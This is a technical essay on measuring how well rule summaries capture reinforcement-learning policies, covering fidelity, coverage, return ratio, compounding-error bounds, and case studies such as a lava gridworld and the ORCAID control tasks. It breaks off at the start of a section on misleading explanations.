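The predicted turns were right between 58% and 99% of the time, depending on how many were at walls and how many at lava. False alarms therefore make up no more than about 12% of pairs, and missed turns make up between 8% and 20%. Turns of all kinds make up 24% to 36% of the log, so always predicting "forward" would be right 64% to 76% of the time. The two rules are more accurate than that by 4 to 16 percentage points.

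The left-or-right rules do much better by this standard, even though the two accuracies in the table are similar. The same calculation shows that left and right turns were fairly evenly balanced, so always guessing the more common direction would be right at most about 63% of the time, compared with 84% for the rules.

### The wall rule

In 42% of the logged situations with a wall ahead, the agent went forward, contrary to the rule "Turn if a wall is ahead." This rule ought to be one of the safest in the set, and McCarthy and colleagues call it clear and intuitive. Going forward achieves nothing in these situations, because the environment runs on MiniGrid, where an agent that moves into a wall stays where it is (*Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, 2021).

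An agent that did this regularly would waste many steps, and the bonus for short routes would shrink. The reward figures show that this did not happen in the successful episodes. Let r be the mean return of the 97% of episodes that succeeded and f the mean return of the 3% that failed:

```
0.97 r + 0.03 f = 1.83
```

A failed episode returns −1 if the agent steps into lava and 0 if it runs out of time, so f is between −1 and 0. If f is 0, r is about 1.89, and any lower f makes r higher. The successful episodes therefore came within about 0.01 of the maximum of 1.9, so nearly all of them followed a shortest route or one very close to it.

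McCarthy and colleagues do not give the exact formula for the bonus, so we can only estimate how many wasted steps that allows. If the bonus is 0.9 times the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the actual one, one wasted step on a ten-step route lowers the bonus by about 0.08. The successful episodes could then have contained one wasted step in every six episodes, or roughly 240 in all. That is probably too few to explain the 58% agreement. If the agents faced a wall once in each of the 1,455 successful episodes and turned every time, it would take about 1,050 contradictions to bring the agreement down that far.

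The failed episodes are the likely source. McCarthy and colleagues mention that the agent sometimes got stuck in one position until time ran out. If all 45 failed episodes had ended in lava, r would have to be 1.92 to satisfy the equation, which is more than the maximum. Even allowing for rounding, at least 18 of the 45 must have timed out.

The true number is probably higher. The paper reports a mean return of 1.83 ± 0.37 but does not define the spread. It cannot be the standard deviation between the three seeds, because three averages with a mean of 1.83 and none above 1.9 cannot differ that much. If it is the standard deviation over episodes, then at most about a dozen failures ended in lava and over 30 timed out, because more lava failures would have made the spread wider.

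An agent could get stuck at a wall because the network has no memory and its choice depends only on the current picture. Moving forward into a wall leaves the picture unchanged, so the network keeps choosing forward. The random noise that Rainbow adds to the network for exploration could break this loop, but researchers usually switch it off for tests. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) describes a similar failure in another environment, where a deterministic policy without memory keeps looping through the same path.

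Each repetition adds another pair to the log. In *RandDistShift.py*, the public code for Zhao and colleagues' environment, bumping into the edge counts as a step, and an episode ends after four times as many steps as the grid has squares, or 100 steps on a five-by-five grid. If McCarthy and colleagues kept this limit, eleven agents stuck at a wall would be enough to produce the 1,050 contradictions. If a successful episode takes about eight steps, 30 timed-out episodes would make up 2% of the episodes but about a fifth of the log.

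So the agents probably turned at walls nearly every time, and the 42% probably comes from a small number of failed episodes that were each counted up to a hundred times. This is an inference, because the paper gives neither the step limit nor the number of pairs behind each percentage, and the original log could refute it. Some stuck agents may also have turned back and forth in the open, which would appear in the scores as missed turns.

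Lava deaths have the opposite effect on the percentages. Stepping into lava ends the episode, so each death adds exactly one contradiction to the lava rule, and every step in the first row's 1% disagreement is fatal. An agent stuck at a wall loses only time, yet comparing the two rows would make the wall rule look like the agent's main weakness. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) treat lost time as an acceptable failure in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. They trained DQN agents on similar five-by-five grids, stopped each episode after 50 steps, and found that agents that failed on new grids often ended up in the lava instead of timing out.

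The choice of episodes also matters in later uses of the method. *AutoDOViz* (2023), an IBM tool for building reinforcement-learning agents, fits rules using McCarthy and colleagues' method and lets the user choose up to 20 episodes to include. *AutoDOViz* notes briefly that more episodes make the rules more accurate, but that early ones may not represent the finished agent. With so few episodes, one episode in which the agent gets stuck could dominate the log. Thirteen data scientists tried the tool, but none of their tasks involved the rules.

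### What the patch leaves out

Removing the stuck episodes would probably raise the agreement with the wall rule. But the rules could still refer to the goal only when it is inside the patch, even though the network's input was the whole grid.

Suppose an agent has crossed the grid along the middle row and is facing the far wall. The goal is in one of the two corners, two squares to the left or two squares to the right. The patch is identical in both cases, with a wall ahead and an empty square on either side. The network's input includes the goal's position, so it can turn towards the goal. The rules predict "left" in both cases, because none of the conditions for turning right holds. A rule set that predicted "right" in both cases would be wrong when the goal is in the left corner.

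The choice between going forward and turning has the same problem. Suppose an agent is halfway up the left edge, facing up, with no lava nearby. If the goal is straight across the grid, the agent should turn right and walk four squares. If the goal is in the top right corner, the agent should go forward first, because walking two squares up, turning right and walking four squares across takes seven actions, while turning first takes eight. The patch is again the same in both cases, and the rules predict "forward" for both.

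The summary can fail to use the goal's position even when the goal is inside the patch. The rule "turn right if the goal is to the right" matched the agent's action every time, but it belongs to the second step, which applies only after the first step has predicted a turn. The first step predicts a turn only at lava or a wall. If the goal is immediately to the agent's right and the square ahead is empty, the summary predicts that the agent will walk straight past the goal.

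Judging by the scores, such cases seem common. On the estimates above, the rules miss between a third and just over half of all turns. The agent made every missed turn with neither lava nor a wall directly ahead. Some of these may come from stuck agents turning on the spot, but the rest had some other reason, and the obvious one on this grid is to reach the goal. Someone who had only the table would learn what the agent avoids but very little about where it is going.

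A larger patch would help, and so would a predicate such as "the goal is somewhere to the right". McCarthy and colleagues deliberately kept hand-crafting to a minimum, which makes the result more impressive as a test of the rule learner but worse as a description of the agent.

### The limits the authors state

McCarthy and colleagues present the study as a demonstration in a relatively simple environment and say that more complex tasks would need further work. They also expect a permanent trade-off between a summary's complexity and how much of it a person can take in. They did not try any of the uses they propose for the rules.

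They suggest that careful sampling of trajectories could partly make up for the nuance that a global summary misses. This seems plausible for the wall rule, where the problem probably comes from a few episodes that fill too much of the log. The distant goal would require new predicates whichever trajectories were sampled. They did not test the suggestion; the rules in the table come from complete episodes, with a pair logged at every step.

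## How to measure what a summary captures

McCarthy and colleagues scored their rules by how often the rules matched the moves in the log. How well rules match an agent's moves turns out to be fairly separate from how well they do its job. Because the researchers did not let the rules choose the moves, the scores don't show whether an agent that followed the rules would reach the goal.

### Five figures and what each one answers

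Let π be the agent's policy, π̂ the policy given by the rules, and D a set of recorded states. N(r) is the number of states in D that meet the condition of rule r, and N(r, a) is the number of those states in which the agent took a, the action that r names. G is the average return over many episodes.

```
fidelity on D       =  share of states s in D with π̂(s) = π(s)
accuracy of rule r  =  N(r, a) / N(r)
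coverage of rule r  =  N(r) / |D|
return ratio        =  G(π̂) / G(π)
size                =  number of clauses + number of conditions
```

Fidelity is how often the rules correctly predict the agent's next action. Per-rule accuracy shows how far to rely on a particular rule when it applies, and coverage is how often it applies. The return ratio shows whether the rules could do the agent's job, and size is a rough measure of how much there is to read.

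These measures can differ, as the ten invented decisions from earlier show. With a budget of 5, the best rule set was to turn if lava is ahead, or if a wall is ahead and the left square is empty. It matches nine of the ten actions, so its fidelity is 90%. The lava clause is right all three times it applies, and the wall clause is right both times. Together they cover half the log. The other half gets the default action, forward, which is right four times out of five. The only error is therefore among the decisions that no rule covers, so a reader who checked only the accuracy of the rules would conclude that the summary had no errors.

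A default rule assigns an action to every state that the other rules don't cover, which hides gaps in coverage. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, by Terra and colleagues, therefore measures the share of states that match no condition for any action.

Per-rule accuracy is also easy to confuse with N(r, a) divided by the number of times the agent took action a. The lava clause is 100% accurate, but it accounts for only half of the six turns. Terra and colleagues tried using each ratio to choose between rules that recommend different actions in the same state. Averaged over their experiments, choosing by accuracy matched 68.3% of the agent's actions, compared with 60.3% for the other ratio.

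When actions are continuous, such as the force on a car, the summary and the policy almost never choose exactly the same action. Researchers then usually measure fidelity by the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the two actions. A lower error means higher fidelity. The error depends on the units of the action, so errors from different tasks are not comparable.

The return ratio misleads when returns are negative. If an agent scores −100 and its surrogate −200, the surrogate gets 200% despite being the worse policy. This matters for Pendulum, a standard task in which no reward is above zero. The Pendulum percentages in *ORCAID* rise towards 100 as the surrogates grow, so they must be the agent's return divided by the surrogate's, the reverse of the paper's definition. Subtracting a random policy's return from both returns before dividing gives a safer measure, in which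 a surrogate that only matches the random policy scores 0.

### Fidelity on which states?

Fidelity depends on which set of states is chosen as D. In the first example of the lava grid, the agent visited 10 of 92 possible states, and two short rules matched all ten decisions about whether to turn, so their fidelity on the log is 100%. If they matched the agent in half of the other 82 states, their fidelity over all possible states would be 51 out of 92, or 55%. The log is the right set for predicting the agent on that same grid, but not for predicting it after the starting square is moved.

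The result also depends on whether we count by step or by episode, as the stuck agents in the lava grid suggest. Averaging within each episode first would give every episode the same weight.

The test states should also be ones that the learner was not fitted to. In *ORCAID*, a decision tree of depth 10 for Pendulum had a squared error of 0.017 on its training states and 0.037 on test states. When the states come from a log, holding back whole episodes is better than holding back single pairs, because neighbouring steps of an episode are often nearly identical, so a held-back pair can be almost the same as one in the training data.

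Another set to consider is the states that the rules reach when they are in control. These are the agent's states at the start but may differ after the first wrong action.

### How small errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound in this way and that the possible loss grows with the square of the number of steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result in a form that suits rule summaries. Every episode lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. J(π) is the expected total cost of policy π. If the surrogate disagrees with the agent in a share e of the states that the *agent* visits, then:

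```
J(π̂)  ≤  J(π) + eT²
```

The derivation is short. Let eₜ be the probability of a disagreement at step t, in the states that the agent reaches at that step, so that e is the average of the eₜ. Start the agent and the surrogate in the same state and give them the same luck. They pass through the same states for as long as they choose the same actions, so the probability that they first part at step t is at most eₜ. After that the surrogate could be anywhere. At worst it pays 1 on each of the T − t + 1 steps that remain, where the agent would have paid nothing. Adding up over all steps gives:

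```
extra cost  ≤  Σ eₜ (T − t + 1)  ≤  T Σ eₜ  =  T × eT  =  eT²
```

The full eT² requires all the disagreements to fall on the first step. If they are spread evenly over the episode, the first sum comes to eT(T + 1)/2, about half as much.

Suppose the surrogate has the same chance e of making a mistake at every step, and a single mistake ruins the rest of the episode. The expected number of ruined steps is then the sum of 1 − (1 − e)ᵗ over all steps t. The last column shows the expected number if each mistake ruins only one step.

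| Fidelity | Steps | Bound eT² | Cost if one mistake ruins the rest | Cost if each mistake costs one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 100 | 10 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 99.9% | 200 | 40 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 99% | 100 | 100 | 37.2 | 1 |
| 90% | 100 | 1,000 | 91.0 | 10 |

Doubling the length of the episode nearly quadruples the loss in the fourth column. Over 100 steps, a summary with 99% fidelity could lose anything from 1% to 37% of the possible reward under these two assumptions, and fidelity alone doesn't determine how much. Once eT² exceeds T, the bound is useless, because no policy can lose more than T.

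Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) that is less drastic than falling into lava. A program learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it has only its own previous prediction. With an error rate of 1%, it can make about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100. This assumes that each slip reverses every later answer until another slip reverses them back.

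Later work has changed our understanding of when this happens. Fitting a policy to logged actions is called behaviour cloning, and rule summaries are a case of it. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) summarises a 2024 bound in which the loss grows only in proportion to episode length. The bound applies when the learner minimises an error measure called log-loss and the agent's own policy is among the candidates the learner can choose from.

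Because it is short, a rule set almost inevitably fails the last condition. If six clauses could express the network exactly, more data would eventually remove the errors. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studied surrogates in partially observable tasks, a setting similar to giving a rule learner a small patch of a grid while the network gets the whole grid. Behaviour cloning there did much worse as episodes got longer. Episode length had mattered little in earlier experiments where the learner could represent the expert, which suggests that the decline comes mainly from the learner's inability to express the policy and less from a shortage of data. If so, logging more episodes would do little for a summary with too few predicates.

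*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding errors as comparatively mild with discrete actions, but cites a proof that they can grow exponentially in continuous control, regardless of the learning procedure. The bound above doesn't help with continuous actions. A surrogate that applies a force of 0.51 where the agent applied 0.50 counts as disagreeing, so e is close to 1 from the start.

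### When disagreement costs nothing

A surrogate can also match the agent's return despite low fidelity. Take an open five-by-five grid on which the agent moves by compass direction from the bottom left corner to the top right. Every shortest route has four moves right and four moves up, in any order. The agent goes right first and then up, and the surrogate goes up first and then right. On the agent's route, they disagree in the four squares before the bottom right corner and agree in the next four, so fidelity is 50%. The return ratio is still 100%, because both routes take eight steps. With e = 0.5 and T = 8, the bound eT² allows an extra cost of 32.

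Ross and colleagues have a second bound that explains this case. Here e is the share of disagreements in the states that the *surrogate* visits, and u is the most that a single deviation can cost if the agent takes over immediately afterwards:

```
J(π̂)  ≤  J(π) + ueT
```

The proof compares a run in which the surrogate acts for t steps and the agent finishes with one in which the surrogate acts for t − 1 steps and the agent finishes. The runs differ only in whether the surrogate or the agent chooses the action at step t. This difference adds at most u, and adds nothing if the two agree. Summing the T comparisons gives the bound.

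On the open grid, u is 0 because the agent can still take a shortest route after any move the surrogate makes. In tasks where the agent can recover within a few steps, u is small. Beside a cliff, u can be as large as the number of steps left in the episode, and the bound is then no better than eT².

So a surrogate can disagree with the agent half the time and lose no return, yet still describe the agent poorly. Someone who relied on it to stay out of the agent's way on the grid would wait in the wrong place. The reward doesn't depend on that difference, so the return ratio doesn't reflect it.

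### ORCAID on nine control tasks

*ORCAID* (July 2026) provides one of the fuller sets of measurements, reporting error, return and size for four kinds of surrogate on nine tasks. Its own surrogates are oblique rules for continuous actions. Each rule covers a region of the state space and contains a linear formula for the action, so the action can vary smoothly within the region.

The program runs the agent and logs the states it visits. Many of these states cluster around a few places, such as the starting position, so the program groups similar states and draws from all groups equally. It adds a little random noise to the centre of each chosen group and computes what the agent would do there. The learner therefore trains on states that are more evenly spread than the agent's actual visits, including some just off the agent's path.

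The program then builds the tree. It cuts the state space in two along a weighted sum of features, fits a linear formula on each side, and scores the cut by the squared error that remains. It tries many random cuts, each drawn through a few states. If the best cut still leaves too much error, the program adjusts that cut's weights with an evolutionary search. It repeats this process on each side until the formulas fit well enough, too few states remain, or the tree reaches its maximum depth. It also drops features from a formula when removing them hardly raises the error.

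Neighbouring regions often have nearly the same formula. The program merges two of them if one formula fits both well enough, for instance if neither region's error rises by more than 5%. It then shortens the merged conditions with the Quine-McCluskey algorithm. An outer loop called DAgger adds states reached by following the rules and repeats the fitting.

One model for Mountain Car has two rules. If any of three conditions holds, the force is 0.8x + 0.4, where x is the car's position. Otherwise it is 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where v is the velocity. The paper reports that this model does as well as the original network. It gives the model a size of 16: five weights inside the conditions, six mentions of a condition in the two rules, and five numbers in the formulas. This count is stricter than that of Dash and colleagues, under which a condition with eight weights would add only 1.

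The experimenters compared the oblique rules with three other kinds of surrogate: ordinary decision trees with one constant action per leaf, Cubist, and RuleFit. Each Cubist rule has its own linear formula, as each oblique rule does, but each of its conditions tests a single feature. RuleFit takes rules from trees and uses them as extra yes-or-no inputs to one linear formula for the whole state space. All four methods used the DAgger loop. For each task, the experimenters trained three agents, fitted each kind of surrogate three times per agent, and ran every model for 1,000 episodes. Each cell below gives the return as a percentage of the agent's, the squared error in thousandths, and the size.

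| Task | Oblique rules | Tree | Cubist | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98 / 17 / 24 | 99 / 20 / 185 | 97 / 22 / 49 | 82 / 36 / 61 |
| Pendulum | 92 / 24 / 59 | 93 / 37 / 1,625 | 95 / 21 / 250 | 60 / 104 / 43 |
| Lunar Lander | 90 / 71 / 316 | 39 / 102 / 4,099 | 88 / 64 / 1,161 | 79 / 100 / 137 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84 / 15 / 19 | 85 / 7 / 848 | 82 / 8 / 27 | 78 / 13 / 61 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103 / 12 / 146 | 5 / 42 / 4,147 | 69 / 12 / 1,595 | 7 / 43 / 94 |
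| Reacher | 80 / 3 / 457 | 56 / 7 / 3,328 | 81 / 2 / 4,820 | 42 / 8 / 212 |
| Swimmer | 90 / 59 / 62 | 95 / 58 / 2,384 | 101 / 36 / 2,761 | 87 / 65 / 109 |
| Hopper | 89 / 51 / 720 | 17 / 56 / 4,238 | 86 / 46 / 850 | 85 / 77 / 287 |
| Half Cheetah | 78 / 51 / 3,215 | 47 / 72 / 6,032 | 85 / 42 / 7,500 | 46 / 81 / 721 |

The oblique rules are smaller than the trees and the Cubist models in every row, usually by a wide margin, and they never collapse as the trees do on the Inverted Double Pendulum. Both the linear formulas and the merging contribute. On Pendulum, replacing the formulas with constant actions lowered the return from 92% to 78% at the same depth. Removing the merging lowered the return to 90% and increased the size from 59 to 69.

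The table also shows that error and return are only loosely connected. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling over, the tree has a lower error than RuleFit (56 against 77) but earns 17% of the agent's return, while RuleFit earns 85%. The tree's error is close to that of the oblique rules, which earn 89%. On the Inverted Double Pendulum, Cubist and the oblique rules have the same error, but Cubist earns 69% and the oblique rules earn 103%. *ORCAID* attributes such cases to drift, in which small deviations add up until the surrogate is on a different trajectory. An average error also hides where the errors occur. A surrogate that is slightly wrong everywhere may keep a robot upright, while one that is exact nearly everywhere but badly wrong when the robot stumbles may let it fall.

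The clearest case, in the appendix, is the Inverted Pendulum, where a cart balances a single pole. Cubist with one rule had an error of 17 and earned 101% of the agent's return (standard error 5 points). With two rules, the error fell to 12, but the return also fell, to 63% (standard error 9 points). It took ten rules to bring the return back to 98%. The main comparison uses the four-rule version, which earned 82%, apparently because the experimenters enlarged each model until its test error stopped improving. It leaves out the one-rule version, a single linear formula of size 4 that matched the agent's return and was about a fifth as large as the oblique rules.

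The same appendix allows a comparison at similar sizes, which is fairer than comparing each method's chosen model. Oblique rules have an advantage on several tasks, but not all. On Pendulum, they earn 92% at a size of 59, while Cubist earns 78% at 74. On Lunar Lander, they earn 90% at 316, while Cubist earns 63% at 429. On Half Cheetah, the two methods are level at a size of about 2,000, with 75% for the oblique rules and 77% for Cubist. On Swimmer, the oblique rules earn 93% at 244, and Cubist earns 95% at about 200. On Hopper, RuleFit does about as well as the oblique rules with well under half the size.

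### Scoring explanations written in words

In January 2026, Terra and colleagues measured explanations written as sentences. Their program, like Hayes and Shah's, answers questions such as "when will you do this?" It turns every feature of the recorded states into a level, such as low or high, and then clusters the states for each action. Within each cluster, it keeps the most frequent combinations of levels, up to a set share of the states, and describes them by what they have in common. To score the sentences, the program turns each one back into a rule and tests the rules on the log and in the environment.

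Two of their measures depend only on the summary's text. The first is its length, counted in conditions, and the second is the number of conditions that appear under more than one action. If the same condition is listed for pushing left and for pushing right, it doesn't help a reader predict which the agent will do.

They used pretrained agents for Mountain Car, Lunar Lander and CartPole, another pole-balancing task, with at least 10,000 logged steps for each. The older method of Hayes and Shah produced no explanation for CartPole or Mountain Car, because some action occurred with every combination of levels. On Lunar Lander, it used 56.9 conditions on average and matched every state, while clustering used 24.4 and left 17.2% of states unmatched. The two methods were about equally accurate, at 43% for Hayes and Shah's and 41% for clustering.

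Going from two to five levels per feature raised average accuracy across the four environments from 74.7% to 80.2% and cut the duplicated conditions from 2.9 to 0.8. But the explanations grew from about 15 conditions to 20, and the share of unmatched states rose from 2.1% to 5.0%.

In another test, raising fidelity lowered coverage. When the program kept every recorded combination, it matched every state, but the average F1 score was 42.6%. When it kept the most frequent 70%, 3.7% of states went unmatched and F1 rose to 54.4%. Terra and colleagues conclude that the infrequent states are mostly outliers. They also attribute the poor returns on CartPole and Lunar Lander to wrong actions in a few critical states. Both may be true, but discarding rare states to improve fidelity is likely to remove some of the critical ones too.

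The CartPole returns were poor. With thresholds fitted to the agent's actions, the rules matched 74.0% of the logged actions and kept the pole up for 14.7% of the longest time in the comparison. With thresholds at each feature's median, they matched slightly fewer actions (72.4%) but kept the pole up longer (20.1% of the longest time). On Mountain Car, accuracy and score rose or fell together more often. For example, adjusting the thresholds to raise F1 increased accuracy from 91.6% to 93.7% and improved the score from −68.8 to −63.4, on a scale where −100 means that the car never reached the top.

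The fourth environment is a simulated mobile network with seven base stations and 10,000 users. At each step, the agent can tilt an antenna up or down by one degree or leave it as it is. It receives a reward of 0.6 if the signal is strong enough and another 0.4 if the signal quality is good enough, so it can earn at most 20 over 20 steps.

| Rules | Conditions | Accuracy | Reward in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
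| Clustering, two levels, fewer duplicates | 16.8 | 70.4% | 10.88 |
| Hayes and Shah's method, two levels | 17.0 | 72.0% | 10.54 |
| Clustering, six levels | 21.4 | 78.9% | 9.94 |
| Clustering, six levels, thresholds tuned for F1 | 20.0 | 80.2% | 10.10 |
| The agent itself | | | 11.08 |

The least accurate rules disagree with the agent on three in ten decisions but keep 98% of its reward, while the most accurate rules keep 91%. This is probably because the reward depends only on two thresholds, so a one-degree tilt that crosses neither doesn't reduce the reward at that step. The ranking of the four sets of rules may be partly luck, since the table doesn't show the spread over episodes and each simulation was resource-intensive to run. Luck is less likely to explain how rules that disagree with the agent 30% of the time can keep nearly all of its reward.

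The rules that kept 98% of the agent's return made a slightly different trade-off. They earned more than the agent for signal strength and less for quality, and the total came out nearly the same. A network operator would probably want to know about this difference, which the return ratio does not measure. Terra and colleagues recommend using six levels to explain the agent and two levels to replace it.

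### What to publish with the rules

Fidelity matters most to a reader who needs to predict what the agent will do, while return matters most to one who wants to run the rules in the agent's place. A published summary may have both kinds of reader, so it should report both figures, with enough detail to interpret them.

A report of fidelity should describe the states used to measure it, including which policy was acting, how many episodes and steps the log contains, and whether the learner had already seen those states. It should also include the accuracy of always predicting the most common action. It should give both the count N(r) and the percentage for each rule and for the default, which often makes most of the predictions. If the rules can leave a state unmatched or recommend two actions at once, the report should also give the share of such states.

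To measure return, researchers have to put the rules in control and report the average and spread of return for the rules, the agent and a random policy. With almost no extra work, the same runs give a second fidelity figure, the share of states reached by the rules in which the rules and the agent agree. If it is far below the figure from the log, the rules have led to situations they do not describe. Where there is no simulator and a trial would be dangerous, return may be impossible to measure, and the summary then supports claims only about the logged states.

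Anyone reporting the size of a rule set should state what they counted, and preferably also give the scores of one shorter and one longer rule set. The Inverted Pendulum shows why these scores are useful, because the best rule set there was the shortest.

Most of these measurements would have taken little work in the lava grid. McCarthy and colleagues had already run 1,500 episodes with the agents in control. Their rules and defaults give a move for every state, so they could have run another 1,500 with the rules in control and measured the return. Counting the separate episodes behind each percentage would have settled the question about the wall rule.

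## Which individual decisions a global summary loses

McCarthy and colleagues warned that a global summary can miss the nuance of particular decisions, but they did not work out which decisions it misses or why. A rule set can lose a decision because its predicates are too coarse, the situation is too rare to get its own rule, the agent acts on memory or at random, or two actions are equally good. Distinguishing these causes matters because allowing more rules reliably helps only with rarity. Even a rule set that matches every logged action leaves out the consequences of those actions.

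### States that look the same

Suppose a delivery robot reads the label on its parcel, then turns left at a junction for the east wing and right for the west wing. Its log records 120 left turns and 80 right turns at the junction. If the predicates describe only the corridor, the table used to fit the rules has 200 rows that are identical except for the action. The best available rule is "turn left at the junction", which is wrong 80 times. The table omits the label, just as the patch in the lava grid omitted the distant goal.

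A researcher can calculate the lowest possible error before fitting any rules. Group the rows that have the same predicate values. Let n(g) be the number of rows in group g, n(g, a) the number of those rows with action a, and N the size of the log:

```
lowest possible error  =  Σ(over groups g) [ n(g) − max(over a) n(g, a) ] / N
```

If the log has 1,000 rows and only the junction has mixed actions, the lowest possible error is 80/1,000, or 8%. If a rule set has an error of 9%, extra rules could lower it by at most one percentage point, and any further reduction would require better predicates. The lowest possible error is informative only when the groups are fairly large. With enough predicates, every row is in its own group and the figure drops to zero, although no short rule set could reach it.

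### Situations too rare to earn a rule

Now suppose that the predicates do identify the situation. A robot stops whenever there is ice underfoot and a drop ahead, and the clause for this has two conditions, so its cost is 3. The log has 10,000 pairs, and the penalty is AIX360's default of 0.001 per unit of cost:

```
penalty for the clause        =  0.001 × 3        =  0.003
pairs it must correct         =  0.003 × 10,000   =  30
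```

The robot met an icy drop 20 times and stopped every time. Adding a clause for this case would correct all 20 predictions and lower the error by 0.002, but it would raise the penalty by 0.003, so the optimiser leaves it out. The summary then predicts that the robot drives over the edge, which lowers its fidelity by only 0.2 percentage points. The error doesn't account for danger, because every mismatch counts as 1 whether it would waste a step or destroy the robot.

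Logging for longer doesn't help, because the situation's share of the log must exceed the penalty times the clause's complexity. If icy drops stay equally common, a log of 100,000 pairs contains 200 of them, but the clause has to correct 300. Situations that take more conditions to describe need a larger share. One of the refined Mario rules had seven conditions, so under this penalty it would have to correct 80 pairs in 10,000.

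Other learners use different thresholds. Coppens and colleagues required each Mario rule to cover at least 20 samples, a fixed number that any recurring situation will reach if the log is long enough. Tappler and colleagues set a minimum coverage of 1%. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) applied a penalty of 0.005 or 0.01 per rule, regardless of the rule's length, which would be equivalent to 50 or 100 decisions in a log of 10,000.

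A region too small to affect the score can still affect the return. Under the two rules for the muddy grid of Coppens and colleagues, a run that starts at the left edge in a muddy row takes roughly 30 steps, each with a penalty of 1. A single muddy square, with a penalty of 10, therefore raises the run's total penalty by about a third.

### Memory and chance

In the video game Pong, a single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. The Pong agents in *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2023) therefore receive the last four frames. An agent may move its paddle up in one state and down in another with the ball in the same place, so rules that use only the ball's current position cannot distinguish the two states.

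The remedy is to add predicates about earlier moments, but this multiplies the number of predicates. In the lava grid, covering four moments would raise it from 24 to 96. If an agent's memory reaches back to the start of the episode, no fixed number of moments is certain to be enough.

Some policies are random on purpose. A good rock-paper-scissors player chooses each move a third of the time, so no rule can correctly predict more than a third of its moves on average. For any policy that randomises, a rule set's highest possible expected fidelity is the average probability of the policy's most likely action in each state. A rule learner that must output a single action would give a rule such as "play rock", and a reader would wrongly conclude that the player is predictable. Printing all three probabilities would avoid this.

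Coarse predicates, memory and chance all produce log rows with equal predicates and different actions. An analyst with a simulator can tell these causes apart by first restoring a recorded state together with its history and letting the agent choose several times. If its choices vary, the policy is random. If they don't, the analyst can keep the current observation and change the history. If the action then changes, the agent uses memory; otherwise, the predicates are probably too coarse.

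### Ties between good actions

Coppens and colleagues built a learner that accepts any of several equally good actions, which reduced its summary of the muddy-grid policy to two rules: go right, then up. An agent that chose randomly between the two directions would go right only half the time in most squares, even though the "go right" rule counts as correct there.

The two rules omit the agent's indifference between routes, so a reader would wrongly conclude that it prefers to travel along the right-hand edge. Someone who wanted to keep that edge clear would not learn that the agent could do just as well by another route. A rule could print both actions, "right or up", wherever both are acceptable, which would be less tidy but would describe the agent better.

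### What the actions lead to

*TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2021) studies a simulated car on a straight road with a wall at each end. The car has a position and a speed, and at every step it accelerates slightly to the left or right. Hitting a wall ends the episode. In one version, hitting the left wall earns a reward of 1.5, hitting the right wall earns nothing, and every other step earns a reward equal to the car's speed, regardless of direction.

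The best policy for this version includes a small, isolated region in which the car accelerates towards the right wall. The car can no longer avoid the crash there, and going faster still earns reward until it happens. An accurate rule for that region would make the acceleration look like a fault, because a rule fitted to states and actions cannot include this explanation, even if it matches the policy perfectly. Bewley and Lawry note that, in general, trees fitted only to the policy discard the rewards and the order of events, so they cannot show how well the agent is doing or where it is heading.

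### Critical and routine states

Some losses are harmless and others are not, so it helps to measure how much depends on a decision. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The simplest measure is the gap between the best and the worst action:

```
gap(s)  =  max(over a) Q(s, a)  −  min(over a) Q(s, a)
```

A state is critical if its gap exceeds a chosen threshold and routine if it doesn't. On the ten-step route through the lava grid, the gap in front of the lava is 2.9, because turning left leads to a return of 1.9 and going forward to −1. At the start, the worst an agent can do is turn the wrong way and turn back, which wastes two steps. Under the bonus formula assumed earlier for this grid, that lowers the bonus from 0.9 to 0.75, so the gap is 0.15.

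The gap in value between the best and worst actions can exaggerate how much an error in the rules matters. A car on a motorway could swerve off the road at any moment, so the gap is large in nearly every state, even when the rules and the agent differ only over whether to speed up now or a second later. A better measure of a particular error is Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, π̂(s)), the return lost by taking the rule's action once instead of the agent's.

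Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, use a stricter definition. A state is routine under a policy if the whole probability distribution of the return is the same for every action the policy might take there, and critical otherwise. In their example of a program that repairs software, deciding which file contains the bug is critical. Once the program has decided to look at the failing tests, it makes little difference whether it runs all of them or only one.

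A state can be critical under either definition and routine under the other. If one action earns 0.5 for certain and another earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, both average 0.5, so the gap is zero. But the distributions differ, so the state is critical under Pernot and Retault's definition. Their definition compares only actions that the policy takes with nonzero probability. A deterministic policy has just one such action in each state, so under their definition all its states are routine, including the one in front of the lava.

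That makes sense for their purpose of explaining how agents learn, because an agent learns by comparing actions it actually tries. A reader of a rule summary wants to know what would happen if the rule were wrong, which involves actions the agent never takes. The gap is the more useful definition for that reader, despite its arbitrary threshold. Pernot and Retault acknowledge that exactly equal distributions are rare in real tasks and that routineness is a matter of degree.

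Their other concept, decision density (ρ), carries over well. It is the expected number of critical states in an episode divided by the number of steps. They show that a training method that gives a whole episode a single score picks up noise from every routine step. Under their assumptions, the advantage of scoring steps separately grows as 1/√ρ, so it is five times as large at a density of 1% as at 25%.

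Routine steps dominate a fidelity score in a similar way. If 2% of all steps are critical, a summary that is wrong in every critical step can still score 98% by matching the policy in the rest.

### Faithful rules that mislead

A high-fidelity summary can also give a false impression of which inputs a model uses. The best evidence comes from two studies of classifiers that assess people, neither of which involved an agent.

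Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, worked with records of about 32,000 American defendants released on bail. They asked 47 law students which of 37 features a program should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. All the students said it should leave out race and gender. The students most wanted it to use previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

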